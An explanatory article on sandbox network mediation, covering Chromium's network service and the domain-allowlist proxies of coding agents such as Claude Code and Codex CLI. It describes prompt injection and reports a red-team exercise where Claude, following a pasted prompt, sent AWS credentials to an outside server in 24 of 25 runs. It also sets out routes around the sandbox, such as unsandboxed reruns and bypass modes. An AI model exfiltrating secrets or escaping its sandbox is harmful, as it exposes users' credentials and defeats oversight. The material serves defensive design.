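# Network mediation in sandboxes: Chromium's network service and the domain-allowlist proxies of coding agents

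## How a program reaches the network, and where a connection can be checked

In network mediation, a program runs in a sandbox that stops it from opening network connections, and a second program outside the sandbox opens them on its behalf or refuses to. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what a program can read, write or connect to. Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, fetches web pages this way. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which write and run software on a user's machine, use a similar arrangement for the commands they run. A local proxy opens connections only to hostnames on an approved list, called the domain allowlist.

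The arrangement works only if the second program can tell where a connection is going. This is hard because an ordinary web request names its destination in several places, and the program that sends the request writes all of them.

### One upload, step by step

A program that uploads a file to `https://storage.example.com/team-a/report.txt` runs as a process, a running copy of the program with its own memory, which the operating system keeps separate from the memory of other processes. An ordinary process cannot control the network hardware directly. It requests a socket from the kernel, the core of the operating system, and sends and receives bytes through that socket. The kernel can therefore refuse to provide a socket, whatever code the process is running.

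A socket connects to a numeric IP address and a port, a number that distinguishes the services on one machine (443 for encrypted web traffic). The program has only a hostname, so it first looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that maps hostnames to addresses. It sends a query containing `storage.example.com` to a resolver, often a server that the user's internet provider or employer runs. The resolver returns a stored answer or passes the query on towards the servers responsible for `example.com`. In its original form, DNS sends all of this unencrypted. The program then connects its socket to the returned address, and the connection itself carries that address and a port but not the hostname.

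The client and server then set up Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the "s" in "https". They exchange a few opening messages, called the handshake, to agree on keys. During the handshake, the server also presents a certificate, which is a signed statement that it is entitled to the name `storage.example.com`. The client checks the signature and the name, and from then on nobody between the two can read what they send.

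A server at one address often hosts many sites, and it has to pick the right certificate before it can answer. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (Eastlake, 2011) specifies the standard solution, Server Name Indication (SNI), a field in the client's first message that holds the hostname the client is trying to reach. The field may not contain an IP address.

TLS 1.3 encrypts most of the handshake, including the certificate, but leaves the SNI field readable. In *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026) call this field perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 still exposes, and they specify a way to encrypt it. The server's operator publishes a public key, typically through DNS. The client encrypts its real opening message with that key and places it inside an outer message that contains innocuous values. An observer on the network can see which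 hosting provider the client is contacting, but not which of that provider's sites. This protects the user's privacy, but it also prevents a filter that depends on reading SNI from identifying the site.

Once the connection is encrypted, the program sends the HTTP request through it. The request contains a method such as PUT, the path `/team-a/report.txt`, some header lines and the file. The Host header repeats the hostname so that a server with many sites can route the request to the right one. HTTP/1.1 requires this header. According to MDN's *Host header*, a page in Mozilla's reference documentation for web developers, a server may reject a request with no Host line or more than one. HTTP/2 and HTTP/3 put the same information in a field named `:authority`.

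By this point the client has sent the name three times, in the DNS query, the SNI field and the Host header, and the protocols don't force the three to match. Eastlake warns that a client can give one name in the handshake and a different one in the request, and leaves the checking to any server that relies on the two matching. A filter between client and server that reads only one of these fields relies on the client to put the same name in the others.

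### CONNECT and SOCKS5

A proxy is a program that makes connections for other programs. For an unencrypted `http://` address, the client sends the proxy the whole request, and the proxy can read all of it before passing it on. An encrypted request needs a different method because only the client and the server should have the keys.

That method is CONNECT. The client opens a connection to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request, which names a host and a port, here `storage.example.com:443`. There is no default port, so the client has to state one. The proxy looks up the name, opens its own socket to the server and replies with a success code. After that its task is to "blindly forward data in both directions", as MDN's *CONNECT request method* puts it, until one side closes the connection. The client now carries out its TLS handshake with the server through this tunnel, and the proxy passes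 along bytes that it has no key to read. (MDN's list of steps has the proxy making a "secure connection" to the server, which is a little misleading. The proxy's own connection is an ordinary one. The security comes from the TLS session that client and server run through it.)

The proxy takes over two steps of the upload above, the name lookup and the socket to the server. The program no longer needs DNS or a route to the internet, only a way to reach the proxy, so a sandbox can block everything else.

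A proxy that opens tunnels to any destination is dangerous even when no sandbox is involved. MDN warns operators to restrict CONNECT to known ports or to a configurable list of safe targets, and gives the example of spammers who relay email through a loosely configured proxy. Tunnels can carry SSH (remote login) and FTP (file transfer) as well as web traffic. The coding agent's domain allowlist is a version of that list of safe targets, but the agent's user worries about the client, while the operator of an ordinary proxy mostly worries about abuse by outsiders.

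SOCKS5 does a similar job for programs that do not use HTTP. *SOCKS Protocol Version 5* (Leech, Ganis and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a way to get through corporate firewalls. The client connects to the proxy, the two agree on an authentication method (which may be none), and the client sends a request containing a command, a destination and a port. One byte of the request marks the destination as an IPv4 address, an IPv6 address or a domain name. The proxy then connects or refuses, and the protocol has a reply code for "connection not allowed by ruleset". SOCKS5 can also relay UDP, which sends separate packets without first setting up a connection. A UDP relay silently drops any packet it will not pass on.

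Both protocols allow the client to give an IP address instead of a hostname. A proxy with a list of hostnames then has nothing to compare against the list, so its designers need a separate rule for such requests, and the simplest is to refuse them.

### How programs learn that there is a proxy

Programs usually get their proxy settings from environment variables, which are named text values that a process receives from the process that started it. *Proxy environment variables*, part of the manual for the widely used command-line transfer tool curl, describes the usual set. `https_proxy` or `HTTPS_PROXY` holds the address of the proxy for `https` requests, `http_proxy` holds the address for unencrypted `http` requests, `ALL_PROXY` covers any protocol without its own variable, and `NO_PROXY` lists hosts to contact directly.

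No standard defines how programs should read the proxy environment variables. GitLab (2021), the company behind a code-hosting platform, traced the convention to libwww, the CERN software library that most web clients used in 1994, and compared how curl, the download tool wget and the programming languages Ruby, Python and Go handled the variables. All five read the lower-case `https_proxy`, and all but wget also read the upper-case form. When the two forms held different values, Go used the upper-case one, while curl, Ruby and Python used the lower-case one. One GitLab customer spent a weekend tracing a failure to this difference. A stale `no_proxy` value contradicted the correct `NO_PROXY`, so services written in Go reached an internal server directly, while a Ruby service in the same installation sent its traffic to the proxy, which rejected it.

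The same entry in the exclusion list can mean different things in different programs. In all five tools GitLab compared, `example.com` also covered every subdomain. According to its documentation, the JavaScript runtime Node.js treats `example.com` as an exact match, and an entry needs a leading dot or an asterisk to include subdomains.

curl ignores `HTTP_PROXY`, the only upper-case proxy variable it does not read, because reading it can create a security hole. Under CGI, an old interface through which web servers run scripts, the server copies each header of an incoming request into an environment variable whose name begins with `HTTP_`. A header named "Proxy" therefore became `HTTP_PROXY`, and anyone who sent the server a request could choose the proxy for the script's own outgoing traffic. curl stopped reading the upper-case form in March 2009, and its manual says that accepting it has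 caused security problems in a lot of other software too.

The proxy variables are a weak means of control because programs can ignore them. Node.js does so unless the user sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY` or passes a flag, and for its standard HTTP functions this works only from versions 22.21.0 and 24.5.0 onwards. Even then, a program's author can override the setting for a single request. A program may bypass the proxy because it is old, because nobody considered proxies when writing it, or because its author wants to avoid them. The sandbox makes the proxy compulsory. If the operating system blocks every other route, a program that ignores the variables cannot connect, which is annoying for the user but prevents the program from sending data out.

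### Five places to check the same upload

Suppose the allowlist contains `storage.example.com`, and the program uploads its report there. A filter could examine the upload at any of five points.

| Where the filter checks | What it can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| IP address, when the socket connects | Destination address and port; amount and timing of traffic | The hostname; which of several sites at that address receives the file; path and content |
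| DNS lookup | The name in the query and the time of the query | Whether a connection follows, and to what address; path and content; the name itself, if the program encrypts its lookups or already has the address |
| Hostname in the proxy request (CONNECT or SOCKS5) | The host and port that the client requests; the address to which the proxy connects; amount and timing of traffic | Path, account, Host header and content |
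| SNI in the TLS handshake | The hostname in the client's first message | The real hostname, if the client uses Encrypted Client Hello; path, account, Host header and content |
| Decrypted content | Method, path, Host header, credentials and the file | Anything that the program encrypted itself before uploading |

A rule that admits an IP address, as in the first row, admits every domain hosted there, and Rescorla and colleagues note that many TLS servers host several domains on one address. A DNS filter checks lookups rather than connections, so a program can look up one name and connect somewhere else. It can also hide the lookup by sending it over an encrypted channel such as DNS over HTTPS.

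Checking the hostname in the proxy request avoids much of this, because the same program checks the name, looks it up and makes the connection. It also adds little overhead and leaves the encryption between client and server intact. But it checks only the hostname. If the path changes from `/team-a/report.txt` to a stranger's folder, the address, lookup, proxy request and SNI in the first four rows all stay the same, so only a filter that reads decrypted content can tell the two uploads apart.

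A proxy can decrypt traffic through TLS termination. It poses as the server to the client, decrypts and inspects the traffic, and encrypts it again for the real server. The client has to accept a certificate that the proxy made, so somebody has to add the proxy's signing authority to the list of authorities the client trusts. Programs keep that list in different places. Node.js, for instance, uses a built-in list from Mozilla by default rather than the operating system's, so a certificate authority that an administrator installs for the whole machine has no effect on it without further settings. The proxy also holds everything the user sends in readable form, including passwords, which makes it a much more attractive target for attackers.

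### Why the program cannot police itself

This machinery is necessary because a browser runs code from websites it has no reason to trust, so it cannot rely on checks made by the program itself. Chromium runs each page's code in a process called a renderer, and its designers assume that a hostile page may exploit a bug there and take over the process. The attacker can then skip any check that runs inside the renderer.

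A coding agent is open to the same kind of takeover, since it installs packages and runs build scripts that other people wrote, any of which may be hostile. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads. This weakness has no close parallel in the browser. The language model inside the agent receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one sequence of text, with no dependable boundary between them. A bug report might ask whoever handles it to attach the project's access keys "for diagnosis", and an agent might comply. This requires no software bug, since the agent would use ordinary tools to make an ordinary upload.

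In both cases, an attacker may be steering the process that holds the data into sending it to someone who should not have it. That process writes the DNS query, the proxy request, the SNI field and the Host header, and it can write whatever suits the attacker. So the check has to run in a separate process that the attacker does not control, and the operating system has to block every route around it. Even then, the separate process relies on messages written by the untrusted one, and a bug in how it reads them can make the check fail.

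## From 2008: how Chromium came to fetch for web pages through a separate process

When Google released Chrome in September 2008, the browser ran the code of web pages in sandboxed processes called renderers, which could not open sockets. When a page needed an image or a script, its renderer sent a message to the browser process, Chromium's privileged main process, which starts the other processes and controls what each may do. The browser process looked up the hostname, made the connection and passed the response back to the renderer.

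Chromium's network stack, the code that handles DNS, TLS, HTTP, caching and cookies, ran in the browser process from the start. Chromium later moved this code into the network service, a component that can run in its own process. A common account incorrectly describes this change as moving networking out of the processes that run web pages.

Chromium's developers proposed the move in 2016, and the code changes took several years. The top-level object of the network stack is the URLRequestContext, which gives access to everything a request needs, such as the cookie store and the code that looks up hostnames. On 14 December 2018, Abd-El-Malek (2018), in *Reland "Stop creating net::URLRequestContext in the browser process"*, stopped the browser process from creating this object when the network service was switched on. The browser process had evidently been creating one until then, so the change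 also shows where the stack used to live. ("Reland" means that the change went in for a second time, here with a fix for Chrome on Android.)

By February 2020, Chrome was running the network service in a separate process for ordinary Windows users. Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020) explains a page that lists the browser's running processes in Chrome 80, then the latest stable release. In the sample output, the network service has its own process, alongside others for graphics, audio and two renderers.

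### One fetch, step by step

Suppose a page at `https://notes.example.org` uses JavaScript's `fetch()` function to read `https://storage.example.com/team-a/report.txt`. Chromium's *Life of a URLRequest*, a guide for engineers new to the code, describes most of the path such a request takes.

The parts of Chromium communicate through Mojo, a system for passing messages between processes. A Mojo pipe has two ends, usually in different processes. Each pipe belongs to an interface, a fixed list of operations, and code at one end can call only those operations. A process cannot use an interface until another process has given it a pipe. Chromium's designers therefore control much of what a renderer can do by choosing which pipes it receives.

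The browser process first requests the page, as it does for every navigation, so it can identify where the page came from without relying on the renderer. It then has the network service create a URLLoaderFactory, an object that starts requests. When the browser process creates a factory, it sets parameters that, according to the guide, "other processes are not trusted to set".

The parameters record who will make the requests. One is the page's origin, the combination of scheme, host and port, here `https://notes.example.org`. Another is the site whose cookies count as the page's own. A third, the NetworkIsolationKey, keeps the cached files and connections of different sites separate, so that one site cannot use those left by another to track a user. The parameters also specify how some of these values change if a server redirects the request. The browser process then gives the renderer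 a pipe to the finished factory, which the renderer can use but cannot alter.

When the page's script calls `fetch()`, the renderer assembles a ResourceRequest, a large structure that contains the URL, the method, the headers and other details. The renderer sends this structure through the factory's pipe, together with a second pipe for the reply. The network service checks that it can handle the request and creates a URLLoader to manage it. A scheduler may delay the request if more urgent ones are waiting.

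The network service then works through the following steps:

1. It decides which cookies the request should carry and attaches them.
2. It looks for a stored copy of the response in its cache, under both the URL and the NetworkIsolationKey.
3. If the cache has no copy, it looks for an idle connection to the same server.
4. If there is none, it looks up `storage.example.com`, connects a socket to the address and sets up TLS.
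5. It sends the request, reads the response headers and saves any new cookies.

The network service sends the response headers to the renderer through the reply pipe. It then sends the body through a separate data pipe, an area of memory that both processes can access, so the renderer gets the file without ever holding a socket. The network service reads the body from the connection in pieces of up to 64 kilobytes and pauses if the renderer falls behind.

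If `storage.example.com` redirects a request for a file to another host, the network service notifies the renderer that made the request, which can cancel it or have the service follow the redirect. If the service follows the redirect, it starts a new job for the new address and works out the cookies again instead of forwarding the old ones.

Pages can also use WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open, and peer-to-peer connections for video calls. Both have their own interfaces, but the code behind them is in the same service.

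The network service also handles DNS lookups. The renderer supplies a hostname, and the service finds the address and makes the connection. Chromium can use the operating system's lookup function or its own resolver, which reads the system's DNS settings. In an older version of the interface through which Chromium's browser process controls the service, the browser process, not the renderer, chooses between them and sets the policy for encrypted lookups. "Off" allows only ordinary lookups, "secure" allows only DNS over HTTPS, and "automatic" tries an encrypted lookup first and falls back to an ordinary one.

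### Why a renderer never receives a NetworkContext

Every factory uses a NetworkContext, which holds a set of cookies, a cache and a pool of connections. Chrome has one for each user profile, including incognito profiles. Another handles requests that aren't tied to a particular user and keeps nothing on disk. On platforms that support installed apps, each app in a profile also has its own.

A process that holds a NetworkContext can create factories and set their parameters. If a renderer held a NetworkContext, an attacker who took over the renderer could create a factory with the origin of the user's bank. The network service would still check each request against the factory's parameters, but the checks would pass because the attacker had set those parameters.

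The NetworkContext has other capabilities that a hostile page could abuse. For example, Chromium's tests use it to open a TCP connection to a chosen address and send bytes. A renderer that could do the same would bypass all the rules that apply to HTTP requests.

The NetworkService interface sits above the NetworkContext, creating the contexts and configuring the service as a whole. In the older version mentioned above, it could also write TLS key material to a file, which someone who had recorded the encrypted traffic could use to decrypt it. Another operation let a chosen process see the raw headers of its requests. According to a comment in the code, this increases the risk if an attacker takes over that process, and should be used only in special cases, such as when developer tools are open.

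The network service's README, as Chromium published it in August 2026, describes both interfaces as trusted and reserves them for the browser process. With only a factory, an attacker in a renderer can start any number of requests, but each goes out under the identity that the browser process assigned to the page.

### What the network service enforces

The network service deliberately contains few browser features. According to the README, features such as extensions and Safe Browsing (Google's warnings about dangerous sites) belong outside it. The developers add code for a feature only when it cannot work otherwise, and they add as little as possible. Two such exceptions are Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS) and Opaque Response Blocking (ORB), the web's rules about which sites may read each other's data. These rules run outside the renderer, so a page that takes over the renderer cannot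 switch them off.

Both rules depend on knowing which page made a request. In each request, the renderer fills in a field naming the origin that started it. The network service compares this field with the origin the factory is locked to. If our page's renderer names `https://bank.example`, the service refuses the request and reports a bad message, and the browser process terminates the renderer. Chromium can be this strict because a correctly working renderer has no need to name the wrong origin.

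The lock's protection depends on keeping sites in separate renderers. If pages from several sites share one renderer, that process holds a factory for each site, and an attacker who takes it over can use all the factories. Desktop Chrome avoids this by giving each site its own process, a design called site isolation. On Android, Chrome saves memory by isolating only some sites, so a takeover there can expose more.

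#### Cookies

A cookie is a small piece of text that a server sends for the browser to store and return with later requests. Many sites use one to recognise a logged-in user, so anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account. The network service stores cookies and attaches them to requests, so a server can receive a cookie without the page reading it.

A site can mark a cookie as SameSite, which restricts when the browser sends it with requests that other sites start. The decision depends on the URL, the site in the factory's parameters and the origin that started the request. The renderer chooses only the URL, because the browser process sets the site and the lock fixes the origin. So a compromised renderer cannot obtain a bank's SameSite cookies by pretending that the user is visiting the bank.

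A site can also mark a cookie as HttpOnly, which means that page scripts may not read it. Scripts read cookies through a restricted interface to the network service, and the service leaves HttpOnly cookies out of its answers. It also removes the header lines that set cookies before it passes a response to a renderer. In normal operation, an HttpOnly cookie never enters the renderer's memory, so an attacker who can read all of that memory will not find it there. (The raw-header permission for developer tools is the exception.)

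The attacker can still use the cookie without seeing it. A hostile script that gets into the bank's own page can send requests to the bank, and the network service will attach the user's session cookie to them. The script can do this only while the page is open, and it cannot copy the cookie for use on another machine.

#### CORS

By default, a page's script may not read a response from another origin. CORS lets a server grant permission through its response headers. In our example, the script can read the report only if the response headers from `storage.example.com` allow `https://notes.example.org` or all origins. The network service checks the headers and returns an error to the renderer if they don't grant permission.

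Before some cross-origin requests, the service sends a preliminary request called a preflight. A PUT request, for example, can change data on the server, so the service sends it only if the server's response to the preflight permits it. A simple form submission needs no preflight, because websites could send those to each other long before CORS existed. The server receives the submission whether or not the page is allowed to read the response. CORS therefore protects data on the receiving server but does little to stop a page from sending out data it already has.

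#### Opaque Response Blocking

Pages have always been able to display images and run scripts from other sites without those sites' permission. The page's code cannot read such an image's contents, but the browser still has to load the image into the renderer. A hostile page could therefore give the address of a user's private account data as the source of an image. The data would not display as a picture, but it would be in the renderer's memory, where an attacker who had taken over the renderer could read it.

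ORB closes the loophole by checking these responses in the network service. It looks at the content type the server declares and, if that is inconclusive, at the first part of the content. If the response looks like a document or a data file rather than something a page can embed, the service withholds it from the renderer.

The page gets a network error for most blocked responses. As of February 2026, Chromium's source code still made an exception for requests that scripts start with `fetch()`, returning an empty response instead. A switch to make these errors too was off by default. The data stays out of the renderer in both cases, so the protection is the same.

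### Destinations stay open

By default, Chromium lets a page send requests to any host on the public internet, and none of the checks above prevents the page from sending out data it can already read. If a user pastes a confidential report into the page at `https://notes.example.org`, the page's script can send the report to a server the user has never heard of. An attacker who takes over the renderer can do the same with anything in the renderer's memory.

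The rules in Chromium's network service keep sites from reading each other's data but largely let each site control where its own data goes. A news page may load pictures, fonts, advertisements and videos from dozens of hosts, and a browser that asked the user about each one would be unusable. A coding agent's proxy, by contrast, starts by checking whether a host is on a list.

By default, a website in Chrome needs permission to contact devices on the user's local network, such as a printer or router. Chrome Security launched this limit in the last quarter of 2025. The February 2026 source code also contained a feature called Connection Allowlists, but it was off by default.

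### Why the stack got its own process

Moving the network stack into a separate process protects the browser process. It placed no new limits on renderers, which were already unable to reach the network in 2008. The stack is a large body of code, mostly in C++, that interprets data from servers across the internet. A memory error in it can let a hostile server run its own code in whichever process contains the stack. When that was the browser process, the attacker immediately had access to all the user's files, because the browser process runs without a sandbox.

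The README gives isolation and stability as the reasons for preferring a separate process. If the network service runs inside the browser process, a crash in the service takes down the whole browser. If it crashes in its own process, the browser process detects the broken pipe and starts a new copy. Requests in progress fail, and every factory from the old copy stops working, so code that holds a factory has to detect this and get another. The browser process does this automatically for page navigations. One of Chromium's Windows tests simulates a crash, creates a new NetworkContext and checks that it can connect again.

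When the network service has its own process, every message between processes adds some delay, and the README tells developers to count these hops carefully. The extra process also uses memory. Chromium can therefore run the service either in a separate process or on a thread inside the browser process, which makes the choice at startup. The other parts of the browser use the same Mojo interfaces in both cases.

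On Android, Chromium runs the service inside the browser process by default. According to the README, this is because of "some unresolved issues", and the goal is to run it in a separate process everywhere. Renderers on Android still have no direct access to the network, and the checks on cookies and origins still run outside them. But a fault in the network stack is a fault in the browser process, as it was in 2008. Android's app sandbox limits the damage to the rest of the phone, though an attacker who exploited the fault would still be inside the process that controls the whole browser.

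### The network process's own sandbox

A separate process prevents a crash from spreading, but by itself it does little to contain an attacker. On a desktop system, a process without a sandbox can usually read all of its user's files, so an attacker who takes over an unsandboxed network process can usually read them even without taking over the browser process.

Such an attack can come from a web page as well as from a server, because the network service has to interpret messages from renderers. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 8530* describes how Chrome's network code on Windows used memory after releasing it, a fault that Google fixed in version 148.0.7778.168. An attacker who already controlled a renderer could potentially use this fault to escape the renderer's sandbox. Chromium's developers rated it high severity. A sandbox around the network process would be another barrier for the attacker.

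This sandbox is harder to design than a renderer's because the network process has to open connections, listen for replies, look up names, store cookies and check certificates. The sandbox therefore cannot block sockets altogether.

On macOS, Chromium uses Seatbelt, a system facility that applies a file of rules to a process. The rules for Chromium's network process allow it to connect to any remote address over TCP and UDP, accept incoming connections and contact the system's DNS service. Its access to files is much narrower. It can use the storage folders that the browser process specifies and the user's folders for cached and temporary files. It can also read DNS settings, certificate databases and the files in which macOS keeps saved credentials. Even with the sandbox on, an attacker who took over the process could therefore read the browser's cookies and send them anywhere, but could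 not reach the user's documents.

The rule file also has a section for Kerberos, a login system common in company networks. A comment recommends removing this section once the developers move the relevant code out of the network service. They have already kept or moved several other sensitive jobs outside the service.

#### Work that stays in the browser process

In Chromium 140, the browser process creates the component that verifies servers' certificates and gives the network service a pipe to it (*network_service_instance_impl.cc*). The older interface handled users' own certificates, which some organisations use to identify staff, in a similar way. When a server asked for proof of identity, the network service sent the data to the browser process for signing and received only the signature, so it did not need to hold the matching private key.

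File uploads also went through the browser process. A renderer could ask to upload a file by giving its path, and a hostile renderer could name a file the user had never selected. The network service passed the list of paths to the browser process, which checked whether the renderer had permission to read every file. If so, the browser process opened the files and passed them to the network service. If it could not provide all of them, it returned an error and no files.

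DNS lookups need similar treatment on Linux. The operating system's lookup function can load add-on modules, which may read files anywhere on the machine or contact other services, so a sandbox rule that covers all of them is hard to write. Version 140 has code for Linux and Android that runs this function in the browser process when the network service has its own process. The network service sends the hostname through a Mojo pipe and gets back the addresses.

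On Windows, Chromium's browser process includes a socket broker, which creates sockets for the sandboxed network process. The network process then makes the connections itself. The broker lets the network service work inside a Windows sandbox and does not limit destinations. A request for a TCP socket contains only the address family (IPv4 or IPv6), so the broker cannot determine where the connection will go.

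Existing users present another difficulty, because their cookies and other data may be in a folder that the sandboxed process cannot open. Chromium has to copy the data to a new folder, give the process access to that folder and delete the old copy. The version 140 code distinguishes twelve outcomes. If the copying fails, the browser goes back to the old folder, even though a sandboxed network process may be unable to read it. The reason given in a code comment is that the user can still recover the data by turning the sandbox off.

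### Which platforms use the sandbox in late 2026

The sandbox for the network process has taken much longer to arrive than the process itself. In June 2019, *Enable Network Service Sandbox on the bots* (Harris, 2019) turned it on for Chromium's automated test machines. But sample output from Chrome 80 on Windows, eight months later, lists the network service as "Not Sandboxed", while both renderers have the strictest setting. According to the accompanying text, services recently moved out of the browser process may run without a sandbox, and the team plans to tighten the limits gradually.

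Sandboxing the network service has taken especially long on Windows. In 2024, Google's release notes for businesses listed it as an upcoming change. Late in 2025, Chromium's developers turned it on by default in the source code, "in preparation for the full launch". On 8 December, Harris (2025) turned it off again in *Revert "Enable network sandbox by default on Windows"*, citing a bug number as the reason.

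The default on Windows a year later is uncertain. peter.sh's *These are the 1,554 command line switches and 4,824 feature flags*, a catalogue of Chromium's settings, still listed the sandbox switch on 14 October 2026 but does not show whether it was on. Google can also turn on features remotely for some users, so the source code alone does not determine what a particular copy of Chrome does. Windows users can check their browser on the `chrome://sandbox` page.

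Some Windows machines could not use the sandbox even with the switch on. In late 2025, Chromium's sandbox settings excluded computers with ARM64 processors because of a fault that the developers had not yet diagnosed. The settings also excluded Windows 10 versions before 20H1, which lack a function that the sandboxed process uses to detect changes in the network connection.

In the same settings, the sandbox is permanently on for macOS and off by default for Linux. The Linux version has two finer controls: a filter on the requests the process can make to the kernel and a list of the files it can open. Both are on by default but have no effect unless somebody turns on the sandbox as a whole. The October 2026 catalogue still describes them this way.

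| Platform | Where the network service runs by default | Sandbox for the network process |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Separate process | Always on |
| Windows | Separate process | Turned off by default again in December 2025; current default uncertain |
| Linux | Separate process | Off by default in the late-2025 source code |
| Android | Inside the browser process | None of its own |

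## October 2025 to January 2026: coding agents get a local proxy in place of direct connections

Chromium's renderers have had no sockets of their own since 2008, but coding agents started with direct network access. When Claude Code launched, the shell commands it ran had the same network access as the user. The main safeguard was a permission prompt, which let Claude Code read files freely but required it to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

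### What approval prompts could not do

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval prompts seemed workable because the typical user is a developer who can read a shell command and judge what it will do. Within weeks the company saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts.

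That figure does not show how many approvals were mistakes. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a careful user would also approve most requests. But the rare dangerous command appears in the same approval prompt as hundreds of safe ones. Experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new users and also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they were watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. That can catch an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but it is much less useful against an upload, which may finish before anyone has read the command.

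An internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 exposed a different weakness. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt listed routine setup steps, but it also asked Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon Web Services credentials and send the contents to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

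All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how often attacks succeed in general. But the reason it worked applies more widely. Anthropic's defences inside the model check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, namely a network control that blocks the upload regardless of the reason for it and a file control that keeps the credentials out of reach.

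Anthropic had already shipped controls of this kind. Its *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands, built on the sandbox-runtime package, which other developers can use for their own programs. A software catalogue's entry for *Sandbox Runtime* dates the open-source release to 20 October 2025. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code no longer had to ask about commands that stayed inside the limits. This figure measures convenience, and the company published no matching count of attacks stopped.

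### Why the sandbox limits files as well as connections

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both network and file limits. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change something on the machine that gives it network access later.

Claude Code's own settings show how that could happen. They can define hooks, commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, and hooks run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command could add a hook to the settings, that hook would run with the user's full access. The sandbox blocks writes to those settings files and to shell startup files in the project folder, but lets commands write elsewhere in the folder.

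Reading is much less restricted. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user lists them as off limits. With these settings, a sandboxed command could still have opened the credentials file in the February test, so the network limit has to stop the upload.

The sandbox is off by default and works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows. On ordinary Windows, Claude Code runs commands without it. If the user turns the sandbox on but a component is missing, Claude Code by default still runs commands, without the sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit at startup instead, which is safer for anyone who relies on the sandbox's limits.

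### An empty network on Linux, a rule on macOS

Linux can place a process in a network namespace, a separate network stack with its own interfaces, addresses and routes. Claude Code uses bubblewrap, an open-source sandboxing tool, to start each command in a namespace that has no connection to the user's network. The command can still create a socket, but a direct connection fails with "Network is unreachable". Any process the command starts is in the same namespace.

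An empty namespace also cuts off the proxy, so Claude Code reaches it through a Unix socket, which connects two programs on the same machine through a file system path instead of an IP address. Such a socket can cross from one network namespace to another. Most programs can connect to a proxy only by host and port, not by file path, so Claude Code uses a small relay program called socat. The relay receives the command's request over an ordinary local connection and passes it through the Unix socket to the proxy outside the sandbox.

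Other Unix sockets on the machine can be dangerous. For example, access to the control socket of Docker, a system for running software in containers, amounts to control of the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code can block Unix sockets with an optional filter built on seccomp, a kernel facility that restricts which requests a process may make to the kernel. Without the filter, the sandbox does not block these sockets.

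macOS has no network namespaces. There, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the same facility that Chromium applies to its network process. The command stays on the machine's normal network, and a Seatbelt rule refuses by default every connection except the one to the proxy. A program that tries to connect directly gets "Operation not permitted".

The Linux version is harder to weaken by accident. On macOS, a developer can set `allowLocalBinding` to let sandboxed commands reach a test server on the same machine, but this also lets them connect to every other service listening there, including a debugger without a password. On Linux the setting has no effect, because a command's local network contains only services the command itself started.

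### The decision at the proxy

Claude Code runs an HTTP proxy and a SOCKS5 proxy outside the sandbox. It sets `HTTP_PROXY`, `HTTPS_PROXY`, `ALL_PROXY` and related variables for each command, so programs that use these variables connect through the proxies without code changes. The proxies check the hostname in each request against lists of allowed and denied domains. By default they do not decrypt traffic, so they rely on the hostname the client supplies.

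The allowed list starts empty. When a command first requests an unlisted host in an ordinary interactive session, the connection waits while Claude Code asks the user for permission. "Yes" allows the host for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" saves it for future sessions. An allowed-list entry without a port permits connections to every port on that host. The proxy always refuses hosts on the denied list.

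Asking users about unlisted hosts still relies partly on their attention, which had already proved unreliable. They get fewer questions than before, each about only a hostname, but an unfamiliar hostname can be hard to judge, and someone who has just pasted in a colleague's instructions may well expect the connection. Since version 2.1.219, users can set `strictAllowlist`, which refuses unlisted hosts without asking. Administrators can impose a similar restriction on a whole organisation.

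Without one of those locks, the list does not always apply when the sandbox is on. Anthropic documents a `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips most prompts. In this mode, the proxy allows hosts that are on neither list. In a separate automatic mode, a second model reviews the hosts that each command requests.

A command can also run outside the sandbox. When the proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code tells the model which host was blocked, and Claude may ask to rerun the command without the sandbox. In the default mode, the user gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". But if the user already has a rule allowing the command, such as one for every `curl` command, that rule approves the rerun with no prompt. Many people probably write such rules to save time, without thinking of them as network permissions. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these reruns.

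In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic acknowledges the weakness. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the limits to each command, and a persuasive planted instruction or a tired user can cause it to exempt a command. The original version of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no process outside had the authority to let it out.

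Users can also replace the built-in proxy with their own, for example to log or inspect traffic. Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and address checks then no longer apply to traffic through the replacement. If a user replaces only the HTTP proxy or only the SOCKS5 proxy, a sandboxed command can still use either one, so both need rules that are strict enough.

### Codex CLI starts with the network off

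*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) reported that commands run by OpenAI's Codex CLI had no outgoing network access by default. Codex sandboxed commands with Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, it used Landlock, a kernel facility, to limit access to files and seccomp to block the system calls needed for networking.

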